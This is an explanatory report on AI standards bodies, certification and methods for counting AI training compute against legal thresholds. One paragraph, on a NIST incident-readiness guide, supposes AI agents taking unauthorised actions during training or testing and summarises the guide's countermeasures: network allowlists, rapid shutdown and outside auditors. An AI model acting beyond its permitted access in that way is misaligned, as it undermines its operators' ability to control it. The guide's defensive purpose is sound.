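# NIST and ISO standards for reporting AI compute and managing AI risk

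## What is a standard, and who writes the ones for AI?

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way to make, measure or manage something. For example, a standard might specify the dimensions of a shipping container or the procedure for testing a helmet. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. International standards bodies have had a committee for artificial intelligence since 2017. The best-known documents in the field are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation governs its AI; the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance from the US government; and EN 18286, which European bodies wrote to support the European Union's AI Act.

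Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have tied legal duties to training compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into making an AI model. Such rules work well only if every developer counts the arithmetic in the same way, and a standard would ordinarily define that method. But regulators, researchers and industry groups have done most of the work on counting, while the standards committees have mostly worked on other things.

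### The bodies

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a non-governmental body based in Geneva. iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 1*, a catalogue page from a seller of standards, dates its founding to 1947 and puts its membership at more than 170 countries. Each country has one member, its national standards body, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States, BSI for Britain and DIN for Germany. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), also in Geneva, does the same work for electrical and electronic technology. Computing concerns both, so they run a joint technical committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 covers AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) traces SC 42 to a resolution passed at a JTC 1 plenary meeting in Vladivostok. SC 42's documents carry the prefix "ISO/IEC".

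SC 42 works on foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases and applications, among other areas (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). It also advises other ISO and IEC committees whose products contain AI. In December 2020, ISO counted 31 participating members, 16 observers, six published standards and 22 in preparation. ISO now credits the subcommittee with 59 standards that bear on the United Nations' development goals, a rough sign of how fast its output has grown. ANSI runs the subcommittee's administration as its secretariat.

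Europe's counterparts to ISO and IEC are CEN, for standards in general, and CENELEC, for electrical ones. Their members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of the EU states and several neighbours, including Britain, Norway and Switzerland. Their joint committee for AI, JTC 21, can adopt an ISO/IEC standard unchanged, as it did with ISO/IEC 22989 on AI terms and concepts, or write its own where European law needs something the international text lacks, as it did with EN 18286. Members of CEN and CENELEC must adopt a European standard as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, whereas ISO's members may choose whether to adopt an ISO standard.

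NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a federal agency within the Department of Commerce. It has laboratories and a long history in the science of measurement, and it does not regulate anyone. ANSI, a private non-profit organisation, is the American member of ISO, rather than NIST. NIST staff do take part in international committees, and NIST describes itself as the federal coordinator for AI standards, responsible for tracking the committees' work and helping government and industry align their positions.

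### How a committee reaches a text

The ISO/IEC Directives, the joint rulebook of the two organisations, divide the work into stages. The committee first votes on a proposal for a new project. If it passes, a working group of experts writes a working draft, and the committee then comments on a fuller version, the committee draft. At the enquiry stage, the text becomes a Draft International Standard (DIS) and goes to a ballot of all the national members, not only those on the committee. The ISO stage codes allow twelve weeks for this ballot. During that time, the national members collect comments at home from companies, ministries, universities and anyone else who sends them.

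Under ISO's rules, the draft then passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If 30 participating members and 10 other countries vote, with no abstentions, the draft needs at least 20 votes in favour from the participating members and can have at most 10 votes against overall. It would still pass if 10 participating members were the only ones to vote against it, but one more vote against, even from a country that had no part in the drafting, would defeat it.

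A draft that fails goes back to the committee, while one that passes usually goes on to a final draft, on which members have two months to vote yes or no, with no technical changes allowed. The two ballots take nearly five months, and the drafting before them commonly takes years. This is slow for a field in which developers release new flagship models several times a year, and it helps explain why AI standards tend to specify procedures and vocabulary, which go out of date slowly, rather than numbers.

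JTC 21 works similarly. National bodies send experts, the draft goes to public enquiry, and a formal vote follows unless the enquiry's result makes it unnecessary. The main difference is that CEN and CENELEC take each country's size into account when counting votes.

Only countries vote, but other organisations can influence the text. ISO lists more than two dozen bodies in liaison with SC 42. Liaison gives these bodies access to the committee's documents and a chance to comment. They include the European Commission, the OECD, UNESCO, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, an industry association that runs benchmarks for AI hardware and software. A few more take part only in working groups, including the European Parliament and the TIC Council, the trade association for testing, inspection and certification companies. Firms that will later charge for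 audits can therefore help draft the text they audit against. They know better than most people which requirements an auditor can check, but they also have a commercial interest in the text containing such requirements.

### Standards, specifications and reports

ISO/IEC documents differ in standing. An International Standard has been through the full process just described. ISO defines it as providing rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. A Technical Specification covers work that is still under development or on which the members cannot yet agree. ISO publishes it so that people can use it and give feedback, and the committee may later turn it into an International Standard. ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring how well a machine-learning system sorts items into classes, was published as a Technical Specification in 2022. A Technical Report provides information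 and contains no requirements. It may survey a field or describe current practice, as ISO/IEC TR 24028 does for the trustworthiness of AI.

An organisation can be certified against a document only if the document contains requirements. ISO standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and an auditor can hold an organisation only to the requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 consists of requirements. ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk, is also an International Standard, but its title includes the word "guidance" and it offers recommendations, so organisations cannot be certified against it.

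### What NIST publishes instead

NIST's AI documents resemble ISO/IEC 23894 in this respect, but NIST produces them differently. Its staff write a draft, often after workshops, and publish it for anyone to comment on. They then decide for themselves what to change, without a vote by countries. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for example, announced a draft on 24 November and set the deadline for comments 90 days later, on 22 February. The finished documents are free, whereas ISO and its members sell theirs.

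For example, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, offers ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) might do something unauthorised during training or testing. It says companies should limit an agent's access to the network, "via a strict allowlist where possible", build the means to shut it down quickly, and work with independent auditors. But phrases such as "where possible" leave the judgement to the company, so an auditor certifying compliance would have to decide what counts as a pass.

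The AI RMF is voluntary in the same sense. NIST has tried to keep it close to the international texts. It has published "crosswalks", tables that match parts of the framework to parts of ISO/IEC 23894 and other documents, and has said that it wants international standards to incorporate the framework. A company that follows either the framework or the international texts will therefore find much of the other familiar.

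### "Super intelligence" in American documents

Readers of recent NIST publications will see the abbreviation "SI" in place of "AI". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence" and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes* (2026) that the order applies to new communications and policy documents, and does not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts. The order also starts work on a proposal to Congress for a new legal definition.

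Until Congress acts, the new term covers exactly what the old one did, because the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people set, including a spam filter. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, so a reader who takes a NIST title in that sense will badly misjudge what the document covers.

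By 30 September, NIST had retitled its main AI page, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), although the menu below still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" (AI RMF). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's centre for AI testing and standards, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" to succeed the AI RMF.

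Elsewhere, adoption of the new term is uneven. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and SC 42 has also kept that term. Wiley Rein warned that companies may have to reconcile federal documents with state laws and international standards that use different words for the same systems. This report uses the older term, which is clearer, except in titles and names.

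### What a standard can fix

Standards differ in what they cover as well as in how binding they are, and confusion about what they cover causes much of the misunderstanding of AI certificates. For cars, for example, a test procedure for fuel consumption specifies how to run the car on rollers, at what speeds and temperature, and how to calculate litres per hundred kilometres, but not what result would be good. A limit on exhaust emissions sets a requirement that the car itself must meet. A quality-management standard for the factory covers how the organisation runs, for instance whether the firm assigns responsibilities, keeps records, investigates defects and corrects their causes. It sets neither a method of measurement nor a requirement for the car.

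Management standards, measurement standards and limits cannot replace one another. A well-run factory can still build a car that burns a lot of fuel, and an emissions limit means little unless everyone measures emissions the same way. In AI, ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for running an organisation, while a legal threshold for training compute is a number, so it depends on a method for measuring compute.

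### Who checks

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets requirements, and how much weight it carries depends largely on who does the checking. In a first-party assessment, an organisation checks itself and declares the result. In a second-party assessment, the checking is done by someone with an interest in the outcome, typically a customer who audits a supplier before signing a contract. In a third-party assessment, it is done by a body independent of both. Certification is a written statement from such a body that a product or an organisation meets a standard.

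ISO publishes standards but does not certify anyone against them. Separate companies, called certification bodies, carry out the audits for a fee. Accreditation bodies, in turn, grant these companies accreditation, which is formal recognition that they are competent and impartial. Many countries have a single national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain. In the United States, a prominent one is ANAB, which belongs to ANSI. Assessors from an accreditation body examine a certification body's procedures and files and observe some of its audits. When a firm holds an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a certification body has audited the firm's management system, and an accreditation body has assessed that certification body. ISO's committee on conformity assessment, CASCO, maintains the separate standards that govern certification and accreditation bodies.

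The accreditation body never audits the firm itself, so it vouches for the auditor's general competence, not for any single finding. Accreditation is not always compulsory, and an unaccredited certification body can often sell certificates that may look much like accredited ones. The AI RMF has no such system of accreditation and certification, so a consultant's opinion on how well a company follows the framework carries only the consultant's own authority.

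### Counting arithmetic

Mathematically, a large language model is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, often billions or more. The model processes text in tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word. During training, the developer's computers run the calculation over enormous numbers of tokens and gradually adjust the parameters so that the model predicts text better. Inference is the use of the trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program, while its parameters stay fixed.

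Both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions on numbers with a fractional part, which computers store in a format known as floating point. One such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Take a tiny piece of a model with three parameters, 0.5, 2 and −1, and feed it the inputs 4, 3 and 2. The computer multiplies each input by its parameter and adds the results:

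(0.5 × 4) + (2 × 3) + (−1 × 2) = 2 + 6 − 2 = 6

That took three multiplications and two additions, or 5 FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of such operations performed during its training.

FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could do the sum above 200 trillion times in a second. Ten thousand of these chips would together reach 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and carry out 10²⁵ FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP as its threshold for the most demanding duties on model developers. Because this threshold is a count of operations in a training run, not a speed, a developer can cross it on slow hardware by letting it run for longer. The two measures are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPs" for the count and "FLOPS" for the speed.

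## Is there a NIST or ISO standard for reporting AI compute?

SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI, does not appear to have a standard for calculating and reporting the total compute used to train a model. On 22 June 2026, ISO listed more than 90 entries in the subcommittee's programme of work, from finished standards to new projects, and none had a title about counting or reporting training compute. The summaries of SC 42's published documents in the ISO/IEC JTC 1 catalogue do not mention such a method either.

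One new SC 42 project is a framework for describing machine-learning models, which might eventually include an entry for training compute. Another covers the data people should provide when they report an AI incident, so the subcommittee is evidently willing to standardise the contents of a report. Both projects were at an early stage in June.

SC 42's list doesn't show what other bodies have done. JTC 21 in Europe and NIST in the United States run their own programmes, and either could take up the subject alone. In its main AI document, the AI RMF, NIST gives no method for reporting compute. It asks organisations to assess the environmental impact of training but lets them choose the measure. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on documenting computing resources but no formula for adding up operations. In February 2025, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and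 Schreier) was still proposing principles for designing such a standard.

Methods for counting AI compute exist outside the standards bodies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, have published work on the subject. But a company that claims to report its training compute "to an ISO standard" should be able to name the document, and the most likely candidates measure something other than training compute.

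### Efficiency and hardware

The closest title on SC 42's list is ISO/IEC TS 42112, *Guidance on machine learning model training efficiency optimization* (2026), a 17-page Technical Specification published in June. It covers how to make training faster and cheaper. Efficiency here means both how long training takes and how much hardware it occupies or how fully it uses that hardware.

Much of the guidance concerns waste. Poor data can force a developer to train a model again. When many chips share the work, they spend time waiting for one another's results, and a fault in one machine can leave many others idle. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, so they can resume after a failure. Saving them also takes time. ISO/IEC recommend remedies such as compressing the data that chips exchange, scheduling work to suit the layout of the network, and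 ending a run early.

An efficiency gain of this sort does not show how many operations a run contained. Suppose a developer trains a model in 30 days on 10,000 chips, then improves the network so that the chips wait less and trains the same model again in 20 days. The second run takes a third fewer chip-days but performs the same number of multiplications and additions. If the developer had instead saved the ten days by stopping early, the number of operations would have fallen. A regulator who knew only about the one-third saving could not tell which had happened. The document's list of abbreviations has an entry for "floating-point" but none for FLOP.

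ISO/IEC TR 17903, *Overview of machine learning computing devices* (2024), is a Technical Report on chips and servers. It describes the features that affect a device's performance, including the number formats it supports, its memory access and the connections between devices. Chips generally work faster on numbers stored with fewer digits, so one chip can have several peak speeds. Anyone who estimates compute from a chip's speed therefore has to know which number format the developer used.

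In preparing the report, the committee ran into a more basic difficulty: "In International Standards, a definition of computing does not exist." ISO/IEC derived a meaning from compound terms such as "cloud computing" and "quantum computing", defining computing as either a system for processing certain kinds of data or the set of actions that such a system performs. Neither is a quantity, so the definition doesn't provide the unit that a law with a compute threshold needs. ISO/IEC assigned the report to SC 42's Working Group 5, which covers the computational characteristics of AI systems and would be a natural group to develop a standard for counting compute.

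### Energy and carbon

Standards bodies have done much more on AI's environmental footprint than on counting the operations AI systems perform. *Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 20226, 2025) covers AI's life cycle, from mining metals to disposing of worn-out devices. Its chapter on measurement includes the energy used by graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips on which developers train most large models), water use, carbon emissions and light pollution from the supply chain. None of the chapter's headings refers to a count of operations.

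The ISO/IEC committee built its vocabulary largely from existing standards. In a draft of the report, it took the definition of carbon intensity from a standard on buildings and replaced "the function of the building" with "the function of the AI system". A committee that wanted to define training compute would have fewer existing definitions to adapt, given what the work on TR 17903 showed about the word "computing".

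One of the measures in TR 20226 has its own standard, ISO/IEC 21031. The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, wrote it, and ISO and IEC adopted it in 2024. It gives a formula for a program's software carbon intensity, or SCI:

SCI = ((E × I) + M) ÷ R

E is the energy the software uses, and I is the carbon emitted per unit of that electricity. M is the software's share of the emissions from making the hardware. R is a unit of use, such as one customer or one chatbot answer.

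For example, if a chatbot uses 2,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day on a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, its electricity use causes 800 kilograms of emissions a day. If its share of the hardware emissions adds 200 kilograms a day and it gives ten million answers a day, its score is 0.1 grams per answer. Moving the chatbot to a grid that emits 100 grams per kWh would lower the score to 0.04 grams, even though the computers would perform the same operations.

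The ISO/IEC 30134 series covers data centres. Its best-known indicator is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, the site uses an extra 0.2 kWh for cooling, power conversion and other overheads for every kWh that goes to the computers. PUE is useful for comparing buildings, but it doesn't show what the computers are used for, so a site that trains language models can have the same PUE as one that stores photographs.

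The series comes from SC 39, the JTC 1 subcommittee for sustainability and data centres. Its scope is resource efficiency, resilience and environmental sustainability, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 39*. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 39 Business Plan 2025* (2026) includes plans for further data-centre indicators and describes extensive liaison with other committees, including SC 42. SC 39 is also planning a Technical Report on AI, ISO/IEC's *AI and sustainable provisioning of IT and data centres*, which reached the working-draft stage on 12 June 2026.

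The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and the IEEE, an international association of engineers, also write standards in this area. In October 2024 the French environment ministry, in partnership with the OECD and UNESCO, brought together experts from ISO, the ITU and the IEEE to keep the three from duplicating one another's work. After four working meetings, the group published the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2025) for the AI summit in Paris. The Coalition issued an update in February 2026. The group's stated purpose is to coordinate work on assessing and reducing AI's environmental impact, and that coordination will not by itself produce a method for counting operations.

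### From energy to operations

Energy figures may become easier to obtain than compute figures. Estimating compute from energy also requires knowing the chips' efficiency, meaning how many operations they perform per joule at full speed, and their utilisation, meaning the share of full speed that the training run achieves. Utilisation matters because chips that are waiting for data still draw power, so a badly organised run uses more energy for the same arithmetic.

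Suppose that a training run takes 30 gigawatt-hours (GWh) at a data centre with a PUE of 1.2. Then 30 ÷ 1.2 = 25 GWh reaches the computers, which is 9 × 10¹³ joules. Assume, for simplicity, that the chips use all of it. The compute is the energy multiplied by the operations per joule and by the utilisation:

| | Newer chips, well used | Older chips, poorly used |
|---|---|---|
| Energy (joules) | 9 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹³ |
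| Operations per joule at full speed | 10¹² | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| Utilisation | 40% | 25% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁴ |

Both runs have the same electricity bill, but one is well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the other is just below it. Estimating compute from a carbon figure has the same problem, and also requires knowing how clean the electricity was and how much of the carbon came from making the hardware.

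### Proposals for a compute standard

Researchers were asking for consistent reporting before the main laws with compute thresholds existed. *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* with data up to March 2023, presents compute as a basic experimental detail, like the data or the design of a model. Without a compute figure, other researchers cannot judge what they would need to repeat an experiment, or whether a new model is better because of a clever idea or more compute. Yet none of the award-winning papers at three leading AI conferences in 2021 stated its compute unambiguously.

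The article recommends reporting the total FLOP of the final training run. It acknowledges that including earlier experiments would be more rigorous but harder. Developers should also state the number format, and giving the hardware and training time is not an acceptable substitute for the FLOP figure. The unit can also cause confusion, because some researchers count "multiply-adds", treating a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one step. A run of 8 × 10²⁴ multiply-adds is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a reader who mistook multiply-adds for FLOP would wrongly place it below the EU threshold.

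CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, wants a broader standard and compares tracking compute to tracking money. Because companies follow shared accounting principles, a firm can combine its dealings with several banks in one set of accounts, and an investor can compare it with another firm. Large companies and cloud providers already track their use of compute, but each does so in its own way. CSET therefore called on NIST, ISO and the IEEE to bring together the companies with the most developed internal systems and turn their practice into a common standard.

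These two proposals would produce different documents. An accounting standard like the one CSET describes would show how much compute a company used and which divisions used it, but the legal thresholds apply to individual models. Even with perfect accounts, a company might have to decide how to divide the compute from an experiment that contributed to three models, or whether to count the compute behind a model it bought. The proposal in *Communications of the ACM* largely avoids these questions by counting only the final training run, which leaves out much of the work that went into the model.

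In a third proposal, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, recommended that NIST and the Department of Energy develop a best practice for assessing the energy that models use in training and inference. It suggested benchmark tests on specified hardware, so that buyers could compare models. Specifying the hardware would remove one of the unknowns in the calculation above for the test, but it would not show which chips the developer used in the original training run or how well it used them.

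### Whether to fix a method now

The main reason to move quickly is that developers already have legal duties that depend on compute. Casper and colleagues point out that ambiguity in how compute is counted could create loopholes. A developer near a threshold has an incentive to choose whichever interpretation gives the lower number. Casper and colleagues want a standard that makes such gaming harder, works the same way across companies and jurisdictions, and doesn't discourage developers from reducing risks. For instance, if compute used to make a model safer counted towards a threshold, a developer just below it would have a reason to do less safety work.

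One argument for waiting is that an early standard could give official status to figures that the available tools cannot produce reliably. *Please Report Your Compute* warns that profilers, programs that record what a computer does while it runs, sometimes count too many operations and sometimes too few. It proposes that the makers of the main training software build in a reliable counter. CSET found that many of the available tools only estimate compute, while others work with a single vendor's products. In its plan for AI standards, NIST notes that foundational technical work is typically necessary before anyone can develop a formal standard.

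A standard could also be out of date by the time it appears. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, has warned that formal standard-setting may lag behind technical developments and that regular updates bring new costs. NTIA was writing about methods for checking AI systems in general, and its warning applies to only part of the compute problem. The definition of a floating-point operation is unlikely to change much in the next few years, but training practices change quickly, so any rule about which activities to include would need regular revision.

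A standards body could therefore set the unit, the number format and the records developers should keep, and leave the list of included activities to a document that is easier to amend, such as a Technical Specification. NIST could probably move even faster, because it doesn't need a ballot of national members.

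## How is training compute counted, and why do counts differ?

A developer can count training compute by working out how many operations the model's design requires for training, or how many the chips carried out. The two totals can differ by a third even when both are correct, because chips often do some of the arithmetic twice. Developers also have to decide which activities count as training, which is hard when a model has learned partly from another model's output.

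Three documents contain detailed rules for counting training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) have an annex on estimating compute for the EU AI Act. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for the same law. It was written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) but does not represent the Commission's views. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends principles in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute.

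### Counting from the design

A dense model uses every parameter to process each token, with about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The forward pass, in which the model turns text into a prediction, therefore takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

During training, a backward pass follows, in which the computer works back through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error in the prediction. Take the first parameter in the small example from earlier, 0.5, whose input was 4, and suppose that the error signal coming back from the later layers is 0.1. The computer multiplies 0.1 by the input. The result, 0.4, measures how sensitive the error is to that parameter, and the computer adds it to a running total over many tokens. It also multiplies 0.1 by the parameter, 0.5, to find out how sensitive the error is to the input, and adds the result to the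 signals from other parts of the model that used the same input. The layer before needs that sum to do its own backward pass. This makes two multiplications and two additions, or 4 FLOP per parameter per token. With the forward pass, the total is 6:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A dense model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹), trained on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³), needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is the run's model FLOP, the arithmetic that the training calculation requires. It is just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

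The formula leaves out some smaller items, mainly part of the work of attention, the step in which a model compares the tokens in a text with one another. That work grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. Only about 5% of that model's training used very long texts, so the gap would be wider for a developer who trained mainly on them. The Commission restricts the formula to models with far more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in their context, the text they process at once. This test is too easy to pass, because a model with 100 billion parameters would pass it even with a context of a billion tokens, at which attention would account for nearly all of the arithmetic.

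### Counting from the hardware

The second method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Suppose the developer of the same model used 8,192 chips for 38 days, or 3.28 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the figure that the European Commission (2025) uses for NVIDIA's H100, and the chips achieved 45% of that speed. The product is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

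The extra 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP comes from recomputing activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. The backward pass needs them, but storing them all can fill a chip's memory, so developers often discard them and compute them again when needed. Recomputing every activation amounts to a second forward pass, so the chips carry out 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. The larger total is the run's hardware FLOP.

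Full recomputation is the extreme case. NVIDIA's documentation page *Activation Recomputation* advises developers to recompute only some activations at first, and all of them only if training still does not fit in memory. In this example, the hardware count passes 10²⁵ once the developer recomputes more than a third of the forward pass.

Utilisation also has more than one meaning. The 45% above is hardware FLOP utilisation, which includes the repeated work. Model FLOP utilisation includes only the arithmetic that the calculation requires, and for this run it is 34%. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. Many monitoring tools use the word for a third quantity, the share of time in which a chip was doing anything, which can be close to 100% even when the chip is running far below its peak speed. The Forum's version of the hardware method leaves out utilisation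 and multiplies chip-days by peak speed. This gives a quick upper limit, and the Forum suggests such methods for initial assessments.

| Method applied to the example | Result (FLOP) | Compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Design formula | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Hardware, 34% model FLOP utilisation | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Hardware, 45% hardware FLOP utilisation | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| Hardware at peak speed throughout | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | Above |

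The Commission's hardware formula uses "the average percentage of GPU utilisation" without specifying which kind. But the Commission says developers need not count recomputation, and the Forum also excludes it because it saves memory without improving the model's capabilities. A developer who follows either document can therefore report 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it uses model FLOP utilisation or subtracts the recomputation.

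Researchers disagree about which method to prefer. *Please Report Your Compute* rates the design method as generally more accurate and the hardware method as often easier for complicated models, and the Forum takes a similar view. Erben and colleagues lean towards the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about a company's designs. But the hardware method cannot separate activities that share chips, so it works better for a rule that counts all activities than for one that exempts some.

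They nevertheless want developers to report both figures and would compare the geometric mean of the two with the threshold. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. In the example, the geometric mean is √(9 × 10²⁴ × 1.2 × 10²⁵), or about 1.04 × 10²⁵, so the model would exceed the threshold. Averaging makes sense when both figures are rough estimates of the same quantity. Here the hardware figure is higher because it includes computation that the Commission excludes, and the average would count part of that computation.

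### The margin of error

The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The margin is wide partly because developers have to make the first estimate before training starts. If a figure triggers a notification, they must report it to two significant digits. The Commission also expects them to document their assumptions.

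For a reported 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the margin runs from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, so the true figure could be on either side of the 10²⁵ threshold. The same is true of any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵. The margin does not change the threshold, so a developer whose estimate is below 10²⁵ does not have to notify the Commission yet, but should monitor its compute use closely in case the total rises.

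Because the margin is a percentage of the reported figure, it allows larger overestimates than underestimates. If the correct figure is 9.0 × 10²⁴ and a developer reports 1.2 × 10²⁵, the correct figure is 25% below the reported one, which is within the margin. If the two figures are swapped, the correct figure is 33% above the reported one, which is outside the margin.

The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave activities out of detailed tracking if together they use less than 20% of the compute, unless the regulator asks about one of them. They argue that errors of this size matter little when thresholds differ by factors of ten. That is reasonable for a model at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but not for one near the EU threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold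 a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass that threshold in the following months.

### Deciding what belongs to training

A recital in the AI Act's preamble describes cumulative training compute as covering activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the first and usually largest stage), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Based on this, the Commission's rule for the 10²⁵ threshold is that developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

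The Commission uses its lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help decide whether a model is "general-purpose", and for this threshold it counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. One model can therefore have two correct totals under the same guidelines. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, treats the 10²³ figure as current. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

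Erben and colleagues count an activity if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. They exclude anything that another developer could reuse, such as an ordinary data set. The Forum has no such general test, only a list of principles with gaps.

| | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
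| Mixture-of-experts | No separate rule | Active parameters only | May ignore the routing network |
| Number precision | All formats equal | Operations actually performed | All formats equal |
| Failed experiments | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Private synthetic data | Included | Mostly excluded | No rule |
| Training of a teacher model | Excluded | Excluded | No rule |
| Reinforcement learning | No separate rule | Included, with the model's own practice | No rule |
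| Merged models | Included | Shared parts counted once | Included if trained further together |
| Later fine-tuning | Included if by the same provider | Included | Report the best variant only |

### Sparse models and number formats

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called "experts". Such a model might have a trillion parameters but use only 50 billion of them for any one token. If it were trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula would give 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP using active parameters and 9 × 10²⁵ using all parameters. The second figure is twenty times as high because it mostly counts operations that never took place. Erben and colleagues therefore count only active parameters. The Commission's formula uses the total number of parameters, but the Commission offers it only for dense models. Its more general rule, which multiplies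 the number of passes by the operations in each pass, gives the same answer as counting active parameters.

The Commission and the Forum count every operation the same, regardless of the length of the numbers involved, and the Forum explicitly includes operations on whole numbers. Halving the length, say from 32 bits to 16, typically doubles a chip's speed, but they don't adjust for length because it has little effect on capability. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers and the same count of operations.

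Equal counting is harder to apply to experimental designs such as BitNet, which replace most multiplications with simpler operations. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations actually performed. They suggest that the 6 in the formula might fall to 0.16 for a large model of this type, but they get 0.16 by dividing 6 by about 38, the factor by which energy use falls. An addition that uses less energy still counts as one operation, so counting all operations equally would give a much smaller reduction.

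### Failed experiments and synthetic data

All three documents leave out abandoned versions of a model. The Forum excludes them because nothing from them goes explicitly into the final model, while Erben and colleagues compare the lessons from them to those of earlier published research. The European Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research or failed attempts to generate useful data. Leaving this compute out makes the count simpler, but a developer who ran hundreds of experiments to find the best training recipe can report the same figure as one who guessed it. The Commission's wording also leaves unclear whether the compute counts when an AI agent runs the experiments and applies the lessons itself.

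Crashes during the main run have a smaller effect. After a crash, the chips redo the work done since the last checkpoint, which raises the hardware count but not the design count. Hardware failed about every three hours during the training of Llama 3, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilisation by only about 1%.

Synthetic data, which is text that a model generates for training, causes more serious disagreement. If the data is private, the Commission counts the forward passes that produced it, including those for samples the developer discarded. Suppose 600 billion of the 15 trillion tokens in the worked example are synthetic, and the developer kept one generated token in ten. The generating model then produced 6 trillion tokens. If it also had 100 billion parameters, generating them at 2 FLOP per parameter per token adds 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings the total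 to 1.02 × 10²⁵ and puts the trained model over the threshold.

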